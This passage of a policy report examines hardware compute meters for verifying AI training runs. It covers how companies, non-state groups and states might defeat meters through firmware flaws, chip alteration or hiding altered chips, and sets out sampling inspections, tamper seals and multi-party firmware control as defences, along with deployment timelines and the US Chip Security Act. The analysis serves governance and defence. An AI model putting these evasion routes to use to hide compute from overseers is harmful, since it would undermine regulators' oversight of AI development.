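| Existing counters | lowest, mainly new firmware | the owner can reach the counters | the chipmaker, and the owner to some extent | closest to use, but with no sealed log today |
| Security blocks | 0.5% of an H100's transistors, before stronger defences | little room for defences in each block | the designer and manufacturer of the chip | needs research and new chips |
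| Guarantee processor | research of $10–100 million, plus hardware for each chip or group | one target for attackers | the makers of the processor and enclosure, and the source of the count | needs research, but may fit existing machines |
| External power meter | equipment and installation | uncertain energy per operation, and cables that bypass it | the meter's maker, the laboratory and the seals | meters exist, but the conversion to operations needs work |

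Ansari suggests starting with existing counters where companies cooperate with a domestic regulator, and using guarantee processors for international agreements. This plan makes sense if the regulator adds external power meters, because a company that cooperates with a survey may behave differently when a low reading exempts it from legal duties.

### Commercial, non-state and state attackers

The protection a meter needs depends on what an attacker can do and whether they mind being caught. Ansari sorts attackers by capability.

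Companies trying to cheat a meter would mostly look for flaws in its firmware or in the rules for counting compute. They have skilled engineers but also many potential whistleblowers, so only a few trusted employees could know about the cheating. Cheating would still be possible. Petrie and Aarne point out that dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the changes that let the company cheat on emissions tests.

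Well-funded non-state groups in countries with weak enforcement could attack selected chips with commercially available laboratory equipment. States can also edit a chip's circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be extremely expensive. A state could instead plant a weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run, and Ansari considers this threat more serious.

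Inspecting a random sample works well against attacks that someone has to repeat on each chip they alter. To hide 30 per cent of a cluster's work by disabling meters, a developer with 100,000 chips would have to alter about 30,000. If an inspector examined 20 chips at random and could always recognise an altered one, the chance of finding none would be 0.7^20, or under 0.1 per cent. If the inspector recognised only half of the altered chips, the chance would be about 4 per cent.

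Inspecting a sample of chips is much less useful against a firmware flaw that the owner can exploit on every chip and then reverse before a visit. It also fails if every chip has the same hidden weakness and the inspector has no sound chip to compare them with. The owner might hide altered chips by reporting them as lost, so inspectors should count missing chips as if they had run at full speed.

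### Whether evidence of tampering is enough

Ansari argues that protection only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and leave evidence when a state cheats. Nuclear inspectors work on the same principle. Their seals do not physically stop a government from moving uranium, but a government that wants to keep the violation secret has to avoid leaving any trace.

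The argument is particularly strong for certifying a total, because the inspector only has to decide whether to accept a record of past work. If a seal is broken, the inspector can reject the reading and assume the chip ran at its peak. At a normal utilisation of 40 per cent, that assumption multiplies the chip's counted work by 2.5. Breaking seals would therefore raise a developer's total. If accidents broke 0.1 per cent of an honest developer's seals, its total would rise by only 0.15 per cent.

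However, a state may be willing to be caught. If a treaty bans a model and a government decides that having it is worth the consequences, broken seals only reveal the tampering to other governments. Iran, for example, openly removed IAEA cameras in 2022. A large company might also accept being caught if the penalty were smaller than the commercial advantage.

One answer is to detect tampering faster. A cluster of 100,000 chips can perform 10^25 operations in about three days, so a yearly inspection would come too late to stop a forbidden run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each enclosure could regularly send a signal that it is intact, and inspectors would investigate any enclosure that stopped sending it.

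A chip could also be made to disable itself when someone opens its enclosure, but false alarms would disable chips too. If each enclosure had one false alarm in a thousand years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 100 a year. Self-disabling might not stop a state either, since Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers can probably defeat today's best enclosures. Evidence of tampering, combined with prompt inspection, seems enough for domestic law, but it is enough for a treaty only if other governments can respond before the violator has benefited.

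### What readings reveal

A regulator would learn little more from a single total at the end of training than from the developer's own declaration. Minute-by-minute readings from every chip would reveal much more, including when a run started, how often it failed and how efficiently the developer used its chips. A competitor that obtained these readings could estimate the size of the developer's next model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that even the fear of such leaks could push developers to work faster to stay ahead.

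Inspectors need some of that detail to find gaps and faults. The developer could keep the full log and send only its hash, as with the network records described earlier. Alternatively, a guarantee processor could certify only that the total is below the limit. In both cases, the developer should be able to read every outgoing message, and a fixed message format would leave little room for hidden data.

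A chip's owner has to be able to confirm that the meter reports only a total. Owners have reason to ask for this. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which gave government agencies a built-in way to listen to telephone calls once they had shown legal authority. People objected to the loss of privacy and to weaknesses in the technology, and few companies or customers adopted it. A meter that reports only a total is far less intrusive than the Clipper chip.

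### Distrust of the chipmaker

Nvidia's firmware is closed, and whoever controls the firmware can change how a chip counts compute. A Chinese developer might suspect that the American government had a backdoor into the meter. A foreign regulator might worry that Nvidia would favour its biggest customers. Outside experts could not easily settle either doubt by examining the chip, because accelerators are so complex that hidden circuits are hard to find.

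A small guarantee processor would be easier to check. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing its design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen processors. Three manufacturers in different countries could each supply a processor, and a device would accept a result only if two of the three agreed. They also suggest that several parties approve any firmware update, so that neither the chipmaker nor any single government could change the meter alone.

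These measures help less with the accelerator, whose design will remain too complex and too commercially valuable to publish in full. Governments that distrust the accelerator's maker would have to rely more on external meters.

### Development and deployment

If work on a chip meter began at the start of 2027, it would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. This assumes that development takes 18 months to 4 years and deployment about 4 more, an estimate that Ansari cites. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work.

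Both estimates depend on how quickly companies buy new chips. Petrie and Aarne cite growth of about 2.3 times a year in Nvidia's installed computing power. At that rate, chips made before the change would provide about 8 per cent of the total after three years, even if none were retired. That could still be enough for a very large training run, so inspectors would have to keep track of unmetered chips.

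Equipment that fits existing machines could arrive sooner. Petrie and Aarne think tamper-evident enclosures could be ready in one to three years, and that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years of work. An open design for a guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years. In 2025 they hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but the public prototypes cover only parts of the system. One measures power in fine detail, and the off-switch and job gate described earlier run on small test chips. Nvidia's optional monitoring software is already a product, but it serves data-centre operators and doesn't give an inspector a sealed count.

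Delay also carries a political risk. Ansari argues that governments can require such hardware only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and China is investing heavily to end its dependence on them.

The US House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and Eastland reports that the bill changed little in the later negotiations over the defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" does not require surprise visits, so owners could prepare for them. Inspections of compute meters would have the same weakness.

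The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this.

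Under the Chip Security Act, if the Commerce Department chose location signals, exported chips would need protected identity keys and signed replies, which a compute meter also needs. Manufacturers might not have to add either if the department chose audits. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill would also order a study of further safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorised transfer. The bill's main requirements would not make chips count operations or apply to chips that stay in the United States.
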